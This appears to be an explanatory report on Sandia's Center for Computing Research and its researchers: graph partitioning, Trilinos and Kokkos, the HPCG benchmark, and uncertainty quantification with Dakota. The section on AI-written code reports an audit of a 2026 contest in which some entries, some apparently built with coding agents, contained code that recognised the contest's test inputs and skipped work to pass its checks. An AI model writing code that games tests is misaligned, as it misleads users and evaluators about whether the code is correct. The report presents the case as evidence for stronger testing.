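# Leading figures of Sandia National Laboratories' Center for Computing Research

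## The Center and two of its directors, Bruce Hendrickson and Jennifer Gaudioso

Sandia National Laboratories is one of three laboratories that do research and development for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The others are Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Sandia's main duty is to keep the weapons safe, secure and reliable. It dates from 1949, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs it under contract. Most of its staff work in Albuquerque, New Mexico, or Livermore, California.

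The Center for Computing Research (CCR) is Sandia National Laboratories' research centre for computer science, applied mathematics, simulation software and machine learning. Sandia's *Empowering Innovation Through Advanced Computing Research* describes CCR's work on computer design, software for modelling physical systems, discrete mathematics, data analytics and tools for decision-making.

Five researchers made much of their careers at the Center. Bruce Hendrickson worked on how to divide a calculation among many processors, and later directed the Center. Michael Heroux built shared mathematical software and held a leading post in the Exascale Computing Project, the Department of Energy's seven-year, $1.8 billion programme for machines that do a billion billion operations a second. Laura Swiler works on uncertainty quantification, which is estimating how uncertain a model's prediction is.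 Michael Eldred works on reducing the computation this requires, by combining a few runs of an accurate, computationally demanding model with many runs of less demanding ones. Nathaniel Trask designs machine learning models that obey physical laws, such as conservation of mass, whatever values training gives their parameters. Hendrickson, Heroux and Trask have left Sandia, and the Center still lists Swiler and Eldred. Its current director is Jennifer Gaudioso, a chemist who advanced through Sandia's work on biological and chemical threats.

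### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. The weapons kept ageing and engineers kept replacing parts, so the laboratories needed another way to judge whether a weapon would still work. In her written testimony to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Gaudioso (2024) quoted Victor Reis, who was in charge of defence programmes at the Department of Energy when he gave the laboratories ten years to build good enough computer simulations. If they failed, the country would have to go back to testing, "and that will probably not be an option". His demand led to the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, now called the Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme.

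A simulation is a program that uses equations to compute how a physical system behaves. To simulate a crash or a fire, engineers divide the object and its surroundings into a mesh of small cells and give each cell starting values, such as a temperature, a pressure or a speed. The program then calculates how each cell changes over a tiny step of time, based on its neighbours, and repeats this many thousands of times. A fine mesh requires too much computation for one processor. High-performance computing means running one simulation across many processors at once, usually on a supercomputer. Sandia was already doing this before Reis made his demand, and Gaudioso dated its first massively parallel machine to 1990.

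The NNSA's ASC programme funds work tied to the stockpile. The Department of Energy's Office of Science funds research that is more open through its Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) programme. ASCR also funded Sandia's share of the Exascale Computing Project. Sandia adds money from an internal research fund. ASCR and the internal fund both supported Hendrickson's work on graphs.

### Hendrickson's career and the division of work

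Hendrickson studied mathematics and physics at Brown University and earned a doctorate in computer science at Cornell, with a thesis on recovering the shape of a molecule from the distances between its atoms. He then spent 26 years at Sandia, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Bruce Hendrickson, PhD*. There he led the CCR and managed the laboratory's ASC programme. He moved to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2017, and in April 2026 that laboratory's *Bruce Hendrickson* listed him as Principal Associate Director for Computing, leading about 1,400 people.

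Hendrickson was director for only two years or a little more before he went to Livermore. He was a senior manager in 2008 and still held that rank in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia appoints new vice president of science and technology*, which announced the promotion of Rob Leland, a former director of computing research, and mentioned an award from late 2014. In 2015 Hendrickson was signing slides as Director of Computing Research. One set treated the wording of the National Strategic Computing Initiative as a rumour, and the White House issued the initiative that July, so he must have had the job by the middle of the year. He did most of the research that made his name before he became director.

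The best known piece is a graph partitioning method that he and Leland presented in 1995. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Here each point represents a cell of the mesh, and a link joins two cells if the calculation for each uses the other's values. Partitioning divides the points into equal groups, one for each processor, while cutting as few links as possible. If the groups are unequal, some processors sit idle waiting for the slowest. Each cut link requires sending data between processors, which takes far longer than arithmetic.

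A mesh with millions of cells can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the multilevel method first shrinks the graph by merging linked points in pairs until few remain. It splits the small graph, then undoes the mergers level by level, moving points across the border wherever that reduces the cut.

In a small example, eight cells sit in two rows, a b c d above e f g h, with ten links joining each cell to those beside, above or below it. There are 35 ways to divide the cells evenly between two processors. Merging b with c, f with g, a with e, and d with h leaves four points and only three even splits, each of which cuts four of the original links. One of these splits puts a, e, b and c together. Once the mergers are undone so that cells can move singly, swapping c with f reduces the cut from four links to two, the fewest possible for an even split. The pairing here is deliberately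 poor, since two of the mergers straddle the best dividing line, but the last stage corrects this. A real mesh has many levels of merging, and moving one merged point at a high level moves thousands of cells at once.

The paper won the Test of Time award at the 2014 supercomputing conference. Hendrickson also helped turn such methods into software that others could run. One program, Chaco, does partitioning, and the user's guide for its second version came out in 1995. Zoltan, a library from 1999, redivides the work as a simulation changes shape. But Hendrickson had doubts about the approach, and in 1998 he gave a talk called "Graph Partitioning and Parallel Solvers: Has the Emperor No Clothes?" The eight-cell example shows one weakness. In the four-link split, c has links to d and g, which are both on the other processor. It needs to send its value across only once, but counting cut links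 counts it twice.

### Data that will not divide

Partitioning works on a mesh because each cell touches only the cells next to it in physical space, which leaves good places to cut. Many graphs built from data, such as the links between web pages, lack this property. In the talk *Parallel Graph Algorithms*, Hendrickson, Berry and colleagues (2005) argued that these graphs resemble random networks and cannot be partitioned effectively. Hendrickson subtitled the talk "Confessions of a Message-Passing Snob". Message passing is the standard style of parallel programming, in which each processor keeps its own part of the data and sends messages to the rest. He was conceding that his own speciality did not extend to these problems.

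The difficulty is latency, the delay between requesting a value from memory and receiving it. A program searching a graph has to read each link before it can fetch the next item, and it has almost no arithmetic to do while it waits. Ordinary processors rely on caches, small fast memories that hold data stored near whatever the program last used, but these help little when the next item could be anywhere in memory.

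Hendrickson preferred the Cray MTA-2, a machine with no cache. Each of its processors held up to 128 threads and switched to another whenever one was waiting for memory. On a graph of 34 million points and 235 million links, the team found all the connected pieces in 102.7 seconds with one processor and 2.91 seconds with forty, about 35 times faster.

In *Graphs and HPC*, Hendrickson (2008) compared graph searches on BlueGene/L, then the fastest computer in the world, and the MTA-2. BlueGene/L used some 32,000 processors to search for the shortest path between two points, visiting about 200,000 points in 1.5 seconds. One MTA-2 processor visited about 23,000 points of another graph in 0.7 seconds. Hendrickson concluded that four MTA-2 processors equalled the 32,000, and the rates support this, since both work out to roughly 130,000 points a second. But the MTA-2's graph was 125 times smaller,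 and the largest MTA-2 had only 40 processors. The comparison is good evidence that BlueGene/L was inefficient for this kind of search, but much weaker evidence that a machine like the MTA-2 could have handled the bigger graph.

The Department of Energy took an interest. In 2010 the ASCR office requested a white paper from Hendrickson and Richard Murphy on what its exascale plans would mean for data-centric computing. Leland, Murphy, Hendrickson and three others followed it in March 2014 with a longer report, *Large-Scale Data Analytics and Its Relationship to Simulation* (2016). They held that simulation codes run fast by exploiting regular structure and keeping related data close together, while many analytics problems need very small exchanges between unpredictable sets of processors. Leland (2016), in slides under the same title, set the two kinds of program side by side:

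| Property of the program | Simulation | Data analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Uses data stored close together | High | Low |
| Reuses the same data soon after | Moderate | Low |
| Memory needed | Moderate | High |
| Main type of operation | Often decimal arithmetic | Whole-number operations |
| Input and output | Mostly output | Mostly input |

### Can one machine serve both?

Others at Sandia hoped to run physics and data analytics on a single platform. In *Extreme-Scale Computing Grand Challenge (XGC)*, Hemmert, Denton-Hill and colleagues set out to develop the ideas for one, or to establish what prevented it. Their strongest argument was that simulation itself had changed. Leland broke down the instructions in Sandia's engineering codes and found 40% memory operations, 40% whole-number operations and only 10% floating-point arithmetic, the kind traditionally used to advertise supercomputers.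 That mix looks a good deal like analytics. In both fields, moving data had come to take more time and energy than computing with it.

Hendrickson moved some way towards this view. He co-wrote a 2013 report to the Department of Energy's advisory committee on scientific computing, and the draft (Department of Energy, 2013) found "natural synergies" between data-intensive science and exascale computing. By the time he was director, he was telling colleagues that the two communities were more alike than they admitted. In *Data Architectures and Scientific Computing*, Hendrickson (2015) gave four reasons to care about data machines. One was political, in that funders liked the idea of alignment. Another was supply. He called simulation groups "bottom feeders" because manufacturers would design their parts for the data market and the laboratories would have to build supercomputers out of them.

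This claim is narrower than saying that one machine can do everything, which he had denied in 2005. For Leland, greater "coherence" between the fields meant shared components and design principles, in machines that buyers could still configure differently. He said explicitly that it did not mean one system for both.

Hendrickson was right about supply. Sandia's Astra computer used ARM processors, a design common in smartphones, and Gaudioso noted that Nvidia now uses ARM designs in its Grace Hopper AI chips. Researchers from the three weapons laboratories have since run simulations on hardware from Cerebras Systems, which makes an AI processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into separate chips, as other firms do. Gaudioso reported that this hardware ran molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, 179 times faster than the world's leading supercomputer. Sandia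 News' *AI and Computing* later put the advantage over exascale machines at 750 times. Conversely, FedScoop's *National lab official highlights role of government datasets in AI work* noted that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was preparing Frontier, a supercomputer for science, to do AI work.

This does not settle the older argument about graphs. Neural networks, which came to dominate the data market, spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. This work is regular, more like a simulation than like following links through an unpredictable network. A chip that suits both neural networks and molecular dynamics may still be poor at the searches Hendrickson had in mind in 2005. The Center also keeps buying specialised machines. Its researchers work with Hala Point, an Intel system of 1.15 billion artificial neurons loosely modelled on the brain.

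By then Hendrickson was more worried about software. In *Data Analytics, Exascale Architectures and Computer Science*, Hendrickson (2015) described a "virtuous circle" of the previous decades. Cheap clusters, message passing and programs that alternate between computing and exchanging data had suited one another, so each improvement in hardware sped up existing code. For years smaller transistors had also meant faster clocks at the same power. When that stopped, designers turned to more complicated chips with mixed processors and deep layers of memory. Programmers could no longer count on the next machine resembling the last, yet the codes represented billions of dollars of investment. He wanted software layers that hide the hardware from the scientist, and singled out Kokkos, a Sandia library that adapts a program's data layout in memory to each machine without changing the algorithm. In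 2018, a year into the Livermore job, he gave a keynote called "The Day After Tomorrow: The Looming Post-Exascale Crisis".

Livermore's account of his present work still puts simulation first. It describes data science as a growing emphasis.

### From Hendrickson to Gaudioso

James Stewart became the Center's acting director in March 2022. He had run its computational mathematics group and earlier managed its department for optimisation and uncertainty quantification. Sandia National Laboratories' *James R. Stewart* still lists him as acting director, but it is out of date. Gaudioso had taken over by June 2024, when she appeared before Congress as director. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories listed her as director and Stewart as one of three senior managers under her.

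Gaudioso, whose background differs from Hendrickson's, holds a doctorate in physical chemistry from Cornell and joined Sandia in 2002. From 2010 she led a programme to reduce biological and chemical threats abroad, which contributed to the US response to Ebola in West Africa. She later directed a Sandia centre for national security analysis. Like Hendrickson, she has run both the CCR and Sandia's ASC programme, so the director has a say over weapons funding as well as research. She also sits on the laboratory's AI board.

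### What Gaudioso told Congress

At the Joint Economic Committee's hearing on 4 June 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Gaudioso made the case for the national laboratories. She told the senators that the laboratories had the computers, a very large scientific workforce and, above all, data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learned from the internet, she said, but models that learned from physics and chemistry data could do more for science. She imagined a chemistry model as a student intern who had absorbed all the trusted chemistry in the world. Most of the laboratories' data is public, but some, such as data on re-entry vehicles and nuclear weapons, has to stay secret. She proposed training closed models on the secret data to shorten the time it takes to design a weapon.

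In her written testimony, Gaudioso gives three tests for choosing what AI research Sandia should do: whether it has or could build technical strength in the area, whether the NNSA or another agency badly needs the result, and whether industry is unlikely to supply it. The third is close to Hendrickson's reasoning about hardware, since he wanted the laboratories to use technology the data industry was already paying for. The resemblance may only reflect that both were dealing with a commercial sector far richer than their own.

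One of the fields Sandia chose is scientific machine learning, which combines machine learning with known science. Gaudioso gave the example of MALA, a program that uses machine learning to speed up calculations of material properties and was developed with a German research centre. Another field is the security and reliability of AI.

Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Gaudioso about a bill that would regulate AI more strictly where the stakes are higher. Gaudioso answered briefly. She agreed that a risk framework was important, but said that researchers were "still in the early stages" of understanding what makes a model trustworthy, including where it is reliable and where it is not. She added that policy should keep pace with what the science can support. The admission is notable because her written testimony presents trustworthy AI as one of the laboratories' strengths. At the hearing she treated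 risk as a matter of reliability and did not raise deliberate misuse, although she had spent years working on biological and chemical threats.

Language models produce false information because they predict statistically what comes next. She expected physics, chemistry and scientific data to constrain those predictions and reduce such errors. She also hoped to cut drug discovery from decades to months, with perhaps 100 days for the next vaccine, but she offered no results to support these hopes.

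Some of what she described has since moved forward. The three weapons laboratories built a prototype of a federated model, which is a single model trained on data held in separate places. Each laboratory keeps its own data, and they share what the model learns. The prototype is relevant to her plan for secret data because the laboratories cannot easily share files, but it is far from a model that designers rely on. Sandia's AI board has agreed on a vision, goals and rules for the whole laboratory. Staff can now load their own data into SandiaAI Chat, an internal chatbot that dates from May 2024. Sandia has also installed El Dorado, the fastest supercomputer in its history and a smaller machine related to Livermore's El Capitan, to prepare software for stockpile work.

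In August 2026, three of the Center's fifteen technical departments had AI or machine learning in their names: AI & Data Science Research, Scientific Machine Learning, and Machine Intelligence and Vis. The Center's published description of its portfolio does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The department count is only a rough measure of AI's share of the Center's work, because the names don't indicate staff or budget. Most of the other twelve departments continue the Center's older work in algorithms, system software, computer architecture, applied mathematics and uncertainty quantification.

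## Michael Heroux and the case for shared scientific software

Kokkos, the library Hendrickson singled out for hiding hardware changes from scientists, began as part of a larger project that Michael Heroux started at Sandia in 2001. Heroux has a doctorate in mathematics from Colorado State University and spent ten years at Cray Research, the supercomputer maker, writing mathematical libraries and adapting engineering programs to new machines. His current *Curriculum Vitae* lists Sandia from 1998 to 2024. He then joined ParaTools, a scientific software company, and took a visiting post at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Since 2025 he has also been a software analyst for Hyperion Research. The *Mike Heroux Biography* on his own website still lists him at Sandia, as does the Exascale Computing Project's archived page, *Michael Heroux*.

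*The Legacy of ECP Software Efforts, Realized and to Come* (Heroux, 2023) lists the three parts of the Exascale Computing Project as application development, software technology, and hardware and integration. Heroux first led the project's work on scientific libraries, then directed all of software technology from November 2017.

### Why write it once

Programs that simulate fires and programs that simulate electronic circuits share little physics, but both have to spread data over many processors and solve very large systems of equations. Heroux thinks specialists should write the code for these tasks once, test it on many machines and maintain it together, so that each scientific team can work on its own problem. In *PESO*, McInnes and Heroux (2025) argued that the Department of Energy gets the most from its software spending through a lasting collection of high-quality libraries and tools.

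Heroux thinks the Exascale project proved the case for shared scientific software. *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025), a set of slides by Sandia's chief research officer, quotes him crediting the project with "a step-function improvement in computational science capabilities". This is the judgment of the man who ran the software effort, and nobody tested it by giving similar teams similar money to write their own code.

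Heroux also wants people to study how scientists make software. In a longer CV, Heroux (2024) calls this "research software science" and describes adding cognitive and social scientists to his teams. As editor of a leading journal on mathematical software, he introduced a form of review in which a referee tries to reproduce a paper's computed results. He also started a fellowship for people who improve scientific software. Universities and laboratories mostly reward publications, so a programmer who spends years maintaining a library may get little credit for it.

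### Trilinos, Kokkos and E4S

Trilinos is a collection of mathematical libraries for large simulations. It began with three packages and now has more than 35, according to Mayr, Heinlein and colleagues (2025), in *Trilinos*. Each package does a distinct job and often has its own developers, but all of them have to meet common rules on documentation, testing and a named contact. The developers sort the packages into five areas:

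- Core packages create data and distribute it among processors. They include Zoltan2, a successor to the Zoltan library that Hendrickson worked on.
- Linear solvers handle systems of equations, with preconditioners that make the systems easier to solve.
- Nonlinear solvers and analysis tools cover optimisation and uncertainty quantification, among other things.
- Discretisation tools turn the equations of physics into something a computer can calculate on a mesh or a cloud of points.
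- The framework area looks after building, testing and documentation.

A team might use a core package called Tpetra to spread the rows of a large table of numbers over thousands of processors. Each processor numbers its own rows from zero, and Tpetra maps those local numbers to positions in the whole table. The team can then pass the table to a solver from another package without rewriting the code that distributes and numbers the rows.

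Kokkos deals with what happens inside each processor. The main makers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic on many supercomputers, promote different programming systems, so a team might otherwise keep several versions of the same program. With Kokkos, the programmer writes one version and specifies whether each operation applies a calculation to every item, combines all the items into one result, or keeps a running total. Kokkos then translates the program for the chip in use.

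It also changes how data is laid out in memory. Suppose a program stores the positions of a million particles in a table, with a row for each particle and columns for x, y and z. On an ordinary processor, one thread usually handles a whole particle, so storing the three numbers in a row side by side helps. On a GPU, neighbouring threads handle neighbouring particles and read their x values at the same moment, so storing all the x values together is faster. The programmer writes the same formula in both cases. Mayr and colleagues report that the Kokkos array inspired a feature of the 2023 standard for C++, the language in which Trilinos is written.

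Several Sandia researchers share credit for Kokkos. Heroux says he founded it as part of Trilinos, designed its core strategy and helped move it out once other users wanted it. It became independent in 2015. H. Carter Edwards, Christian Trott and Daniel Sunderland wrote the 2014 paper that set out the programming model in its present form. Siva Rajamanickam has a claim to be co-founder of the wider family of Kokkos projects. These claims are compatible if "founder" means the person who began the original package, but they do not make Heroux the main author of the Kokkos that people use today.

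E4S, the Extreme-scale Scientific Software Stack, addresses version conflicts between libraries. Two libraries may each work well but require different versions of a third, and a scientist can lose days finding a combination that runs. The E4S team chooses compatible versions, tests them together and distributes them through Spack, a program that installs software and everything it depends on. Release 25.11 of E4S supports GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2023) notes that the collection also includes the main machine learning libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

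### HPCG, a less flattering test of speed

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by Linpack, a test that solves a dense system of equations, in which every unknown appears in every equation. Simulations on a mesh mostly produce sparse systems, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. In 2013 the NNSA asked for a test closer to these simulations, and Heroux designed the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) with Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist long associated with Linpack.

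HPCG sets up a three-dimensional grid with an unknown value at each point. For each interior point, an equation sets 26 times the value there, minus the sum of the values at its 26 neighbours, equal to a known number. The whole system is Ax = b, where A holds the multipliers, x the unknowns and b the known numbers.

1. It starts from a guess for x and computes the residual, r = b − Ax, which measures how far each equation is from balancing.
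2. It makes a rough estimate, z, of the correction needed. To do this it sweeps through the points forwards and backwards, adjusting each to fit its neighbours, on the full grid and on coarser versions of it.
3. It chooses a direction, p, in which to move the guess. The first direction is z, and each later one adds a multiple of the previous direction so that new steps do not undo old ones.
4. It computes how far to move, α = (r·z)/(p·Ap), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
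5. It replaces x with x + αp and r with r − αAp, then returns to the second step.

The score is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the time taken. Computing Ap shows why it is low. For each non-zero entry in A, the processor typically fetches 12 bytes (an 8-byte number and a 4-byte label giving its position) and does only one multiplication and one addition. A chip that can read 3 trillion bytes a second can therefore do at most half a trillion operations a second here, however fast its arithmetic. HPCG is limited mainly by how much data memory can deliver each second, whereas Hendrickson's graph searches were held up by the wait for single items to arrive from memory.

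Linpack is much easier for hardware to run efficiently. Solving n dense equations takes about 2n³/3 operations on a table of n² numbers. With a million equations, each number is used in roughly 670,000 operations, so the processor can load a block into fast memory and work on it for a long time before fetching another.

LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, came first on both tests in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) also gives scores for a new South Korean machine.

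| Machine | Type of processor | Linpack, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Ordinary processors only | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| South Korean machine | Ordinary processors and GPUs | 342.6 | 4.29 | 1.3% |

LineShine does about a hundred operations on Linpack in the time it takes to do one on HPCG. A machine with GPUs has a similar ratio, which suggests that the gap comes from memory more than from any one kind of chip, though two machines are a small sample. The choice of test also affects the rankings, with the Korean machine twelfth on Linpack and eighth on HPCG.

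A real program's speed will often fall between the two scores, and HPCG is the better guide for programs that work on sparse meshes. But HPCG is a single problem, and Heroux notes that all the major manufacturers have tuned versions of it. It has been an official companion to Linpack since 2017, but the gap has not closed. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon still name energy and data movement as the main limits on scientific computing, ahead of peak arithmetic speed.

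### Money, new hardware and code written by AI

Shared software needs maintenance long after the project that paid for it has ended. While still at Sandia, Heroux worked with Ahrens and other colleagues on a proposal he led, *Toward a Post-ECP Software Sustainability Organization (PESO)*, to plan for a successor to the Exascale software effort. He now leads that successor, also called PESO, with Lois Curfman McInnes of Argonne National Laboratory.

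PESO is small, with a 2025 budget of $4 million, including $500,000 each for E4S and Spack (PESO Project, 2026). The Exascale project averaged about $257 million a year, although that also paid for applications and hardware, and other organisations now fund the upkeep of individual libraries. The small budget already strains PESO's testing. Kokkos and several other packages rely on Frank, a computer cluster at the University of Oregon, for GPU testing. Chip makers provide the latest processors for very little, but the racks and file system are old and could fail, and PESO has no money for equipment.

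Heroux has responded by building a lighter organisation. In slides about its design, the PESO Project contrasted its looser group of peers, whose tasks can change, with the Exascale project's central hierarchy and heavy reporting. Trilinos has also joined the High Performance Software Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in 2024 to bring companies, universities and government into the work. PESO and its partners have agreed on a common way to track how well each library is doing, which funders could use to decide which libraries to drop and which to take on. These measures spread the money further but don't guarantee that it will continue.

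A second objection is that shared libraries can fall behind new hardware, as Heroux's own code did. For much of Trilinos's history, its packages relied on Epetra, which he designed and largely wrote. Epetra could not use GPUs or handle problems with more than about two billion unknowns. The developers built replacements, but they kept the old packages in the main collection until 2025. A library with thousands of users is hard to replace quickly because they all have to change their programs too.

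In *Toward a Cohesive AI and Simulation Software Ecosystem for Scientific Innovation*, Heroux, Shende and colleagues (2024) argued that the Department of Energy should support a single collection of software for AI and simulation. AI researchers often install ready-made Python packages and keep services running, while simulation groups tend to compile their own programs and submit them to a queue. The paper warned that government software would lag behind industry's unless outside developers could test their code on the department's machines, which sit behind security barriers. It also recommended a role for independent scientific software companies. Heroux and Shende both worked for one such company, ParaTools.

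A team that can have AI write custom code in an afternoon has less reason to adopt somebody else's library. In *Scientific Software*, the abstract for a May 2026 talk, Heroux (2026) treats AI agents as future users and developers of scientific software. He argues that the old requirements still apply because agents also need software they can find, use and move between machines. He leaves open what "community" will mean when many developers are agents. The abstract deals more with how to adapt libraries than with why people would still want them.

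Better evidence comes from an audit of a 2026 programming contest. The task was QR factorisation, which splits a table of numbers into two simpler ones and is often used to solve equations and fit data. The organisers invited people to enter with AI agents, and the winning program ran 107 times faster than the baseline, a standard NVIDIA routine. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) ran the five fastest entries, all of which had passed the contest's accuracy checks, on 1,050 test cases from the contest's own generator. The winner failed 155 cases, the other four failed 46, 327, 3 and 357, and the NVIDIA routine failed none. Four of the five entries contained code written to recognise the kinds of input the contest used. When one of them found a particular pattern, it processed only 768 of a table's 1,024 columns.

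The audit, which had a Sandia co-author, supports Heroux's belief in testing more than his belief in common libraries. The contest rewarded speed on a fixed set of tests, which gave both people and agents a reason to tailor their programs to those tests. The audit does not show that AI cannot write a reliable library. Nor does it separate AI's mistakes from those of its users, since only one of the five audited entrants is known to have described using coding agents. But it does suggest that reliable checking remains scarce even when code is easy to produce. *Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026) likewise predicts that AI coding tools will strain the existing ways of checking scientific programs. If so, tests may be the most valuable thing for laboratories to share. Fountoulakis and colleagues are going further with a shared library of computer-checked proofs about numerical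 methods, because a proved error bound covers every input that meets its assumptions.

### From Trilinos to the Genesis Mission

Much of the code Heroux wrote for Trilinos is now obsolete. Tpetra has replaced Epetra, and newer packages have replaced his AztecOO and Ifpack, though he helped design several of the successors. The project still uses the arrangement he began, in which separate teams own their packages and follow common rules. It has continued since Heroux, its founder, left Sandia. The 2025 Trilinos paper has 33 authors, 24 of whom gave Sandia as their current employer. The others include Heroux, listed under ParaTools, one retiree, and people at NVIDIA, AMD and European universities.

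Sandia staff also held many of the leading posts in the Exascale project. Sandia National Laboratories' *CCR Staff Honored for Achievements in Exascale Computing* (2025) names 13 people who shared an award from the Secretary of Energy for leading the project, including Heroux, Trott and Rajamanickam.

Rajamanickam is the most direct personal link to Sandia's current AI work. The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research in energy, science and national security with AI. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, laboratory instruments, AI systems and data. *Genesis Mission Platform and National Security Applications* names Rajamanickam as national co-lead for the platform's infrastructure, which covers software and hardware across 17 laboratories. On this platform, AI models propose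 hypotheses, run simulations and experiments, and learn from the results. A demonstration called Aires Tide produced a flight test vehicle in under five months.

According to the same biography, Rajamanickam led the linear solvers in Trilinos, co-founded Kokkos Kernels, a library of common mathematical routines, and is the three weapons laboratories' lead for Chandler, the NNSA's first federated model. The biography does not say that the Trilinos work led to the Genesis post, or that the platform uses that software. The PESO Project draws a more direct connection to Genesis, describing its efforts to prepare simulation software for AI as "aligned with DOE's Genesis Mission". But PESO depends on the department for funding and has good reason to present its work that way. Rajamanickam helped lead Trilinos and now helps lead the AI platform, so it is reasonable to infer that the experience shaped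 the platform, but these sources do not confirm it.

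## Laura Swiler and Michael Eldred on measuring uncertainty in predictions

Laura Swiler and Michael Eldred have spent most of their careers at Sandia on uncertainty quantification, which measures how uncertain a simulation's predictions are. Even a simulation that uses Heroux's well-tested libraries can give inaccurate predictions, because the people running it rarely know the exact conditions they want to simulate. A fire may burn hotter than they assumed, or a material may conduct heat better.

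Swiler joined Sandia in 1995, the year she finished a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon. Before that she studied applied mathematics at Yale and operations research at Stanford, and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories' *Laura Painton Swiler* lists her as a senior scientist in the Center and a developer of Dakota, Sandia's software for uncertainty quantification and design. Eldred, an aerospace engineer with a doctorate from Michigan, led Dakota from its start in 1994 until 2009. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Michael S. Eldred*, he now leads research on its algorithms, in the department that James Stewart once managed.

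Neither profile mentions a change of role in 2026, but both are undated, and Eldred's lists no publications after 2022. He has kept publishing, though, and co-wrote a 2026 conference paper cited in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026).

Both start from the view that a prediction used for a serious decision needs a defensible statement of its uncertainty. Suppose a component fails at 500 degrees and a simulation predicts 450. The 50-degree margin is reassuring if the prediction could be off by 10 degrees, but not if it could be off by 80. In 2014, Eldred, Swiler and colleagues reported in *Overview of Selected DOE/NNSA Predictive Science Initiatives* that all three weapons laboratories regularly used Dakota to assess margins and uncertainties for the nuclear stockpile.

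### Dakota's loop

Dakota began as an internal research project on optimisation, the search for the design that performs best. Sandia added uncertainty quantification a few years later. According to a Department of Energy article, Sandia and Lockheed Martin used the optimisation methods in 2006 to shape an external fuel tank for the F-35 fighter. Simulations replaced some expensive wind tunnel tests, and later test data confirmed the predicted performance. The software is free, and users have downloaded it more than 25,000 times since 2010.

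It works with almost any simulation because it treats the simulation as a closed box. Dakota needs to know which numbers go in and which come out, but nothing about the equations inside. An engineer who wants to know how hot a component gets in a fire might use it like this:

1. The engineer gives a probability distribution for each uncertain input, such as the fire's temperature and the thickness of the casing. Dakota chooses, say, 100 combinations of values. It often uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into 100 equally likely bands, draws one value from each band and shuffles the values into well-mixed combinations. Swiler co-wrote the guide to Sandia's software for this method.
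2. Dakota writes each combination to a file. A script copies the values into the simulation's own input and starts the run.
3. The script extracts the result, here the component's peak temperature, and passes it back.
4. Dakota fits a surrogate, a cheap approximation that predicts the peak temperature directly from the inputs.
5. It evaluates the surrogate at a huge number of random inputs and counts how often the temperature passes the limit.

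Dakota can then repeat the process, choosing new inputs where they would improve the surrogate most. Eldred and Swiler helped develop a version that concentrates new runs near the boundary between failure and survival.

Without a surrogate, the engineer would need far more runs. The error of a plain random sample shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many. Estimating a small probability can take hundreds of thousands of runs, and a single run of the largest simulations takes weeks.

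Many engineers nevertheless kept using older methods. In *The Dakota Project*, a set of slides on how Dakota research reaches its users, Eldred, Geraci and colleagues (2021) complained of "heavy reliance on 1970s technology" in the department's mission work, including small Latin hypercube samples. They thought the obstacle was partly cultural. They responded by fitting newer surrogates to samples that engineers had already run, so trying the new method required no extra simulations.

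### Variation and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation. For example, no two fires burn at quite the same temperature, and further study will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, as when a material property has one fixed value that nobody has measured well.

Mixing random variation with lack of knowledge can give a number that is wrong in every case. Suppose a part's melting point has one of two values, but nobody knows which. At the higher value, 1 fire in 1,000 would destroy the part, compared with 1 in 10 at the lower value. An analyst who treats the melting point as one more random input, with both values equally likely, gets a risk of about 1 in 20, which is wrong for both values. The figure also doesn't show that every part shares the same melting point, so either the whole stock is fairly safe or all of it is at serious risk. A laboratory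 test could determine which value is correct.

Dakota uses nested loops to separate uncertainty about unknown constants from randomness in the inputs. The outer loop picks a value for each unknown constant. The inner loop holds those values fixed, samples the random inputs and computes a probability of failure. The result is a range of probabilities, in this example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

Nested sampling takes many runs, since 100 outer values with 1,000 inner samples each require 100,000. Analysts who use too few outer values may miss the worst case. In a 2011 paper listed in Sandia National Laboratories' *Publications*, Eldred, Swiler and Gary Tang replaced the outer sampling with a search for the highest and lowest answers, and the inner sampling with a polynomial approximation of the model. Eldred's 2021 slides show that on one test problem this approach converged to five or six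 digits within 300 to 400 runs, while nested sampling reached two or three digits after 100 million.

The same slides describe a check on Sandia's own safety studies, which estimate the chance that a system loses its assured safety. To avoid the double loop, the existing tools assumed that ignorance affected only a few quantities applied after the simulation. Under certain conditions this shortcut gave conservative estimates. In other cases its bounds on small probabilities were wrong by orders of magnitude and made the system look safer than it was. The error was largest for the rare accidents the studies are meant to assess, which makes this the slides' best evidence that the distinction matters in practice.

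### Making a few expensive runs go further

Eldred's later research is on multifidelity methods, which combine accurate and cheap models. The cheap model might have a coarser mesh or simpler physics. The simplest method estimates an average:

estimate = H(N) + w × [L(rN) − L(N)]

H(N) is the accurate model's mean over N runs. L(N) is the faster model's mean over the same N sets of inputs, L(rN) is its mean over a larger collection that includes them, and w is a weight.

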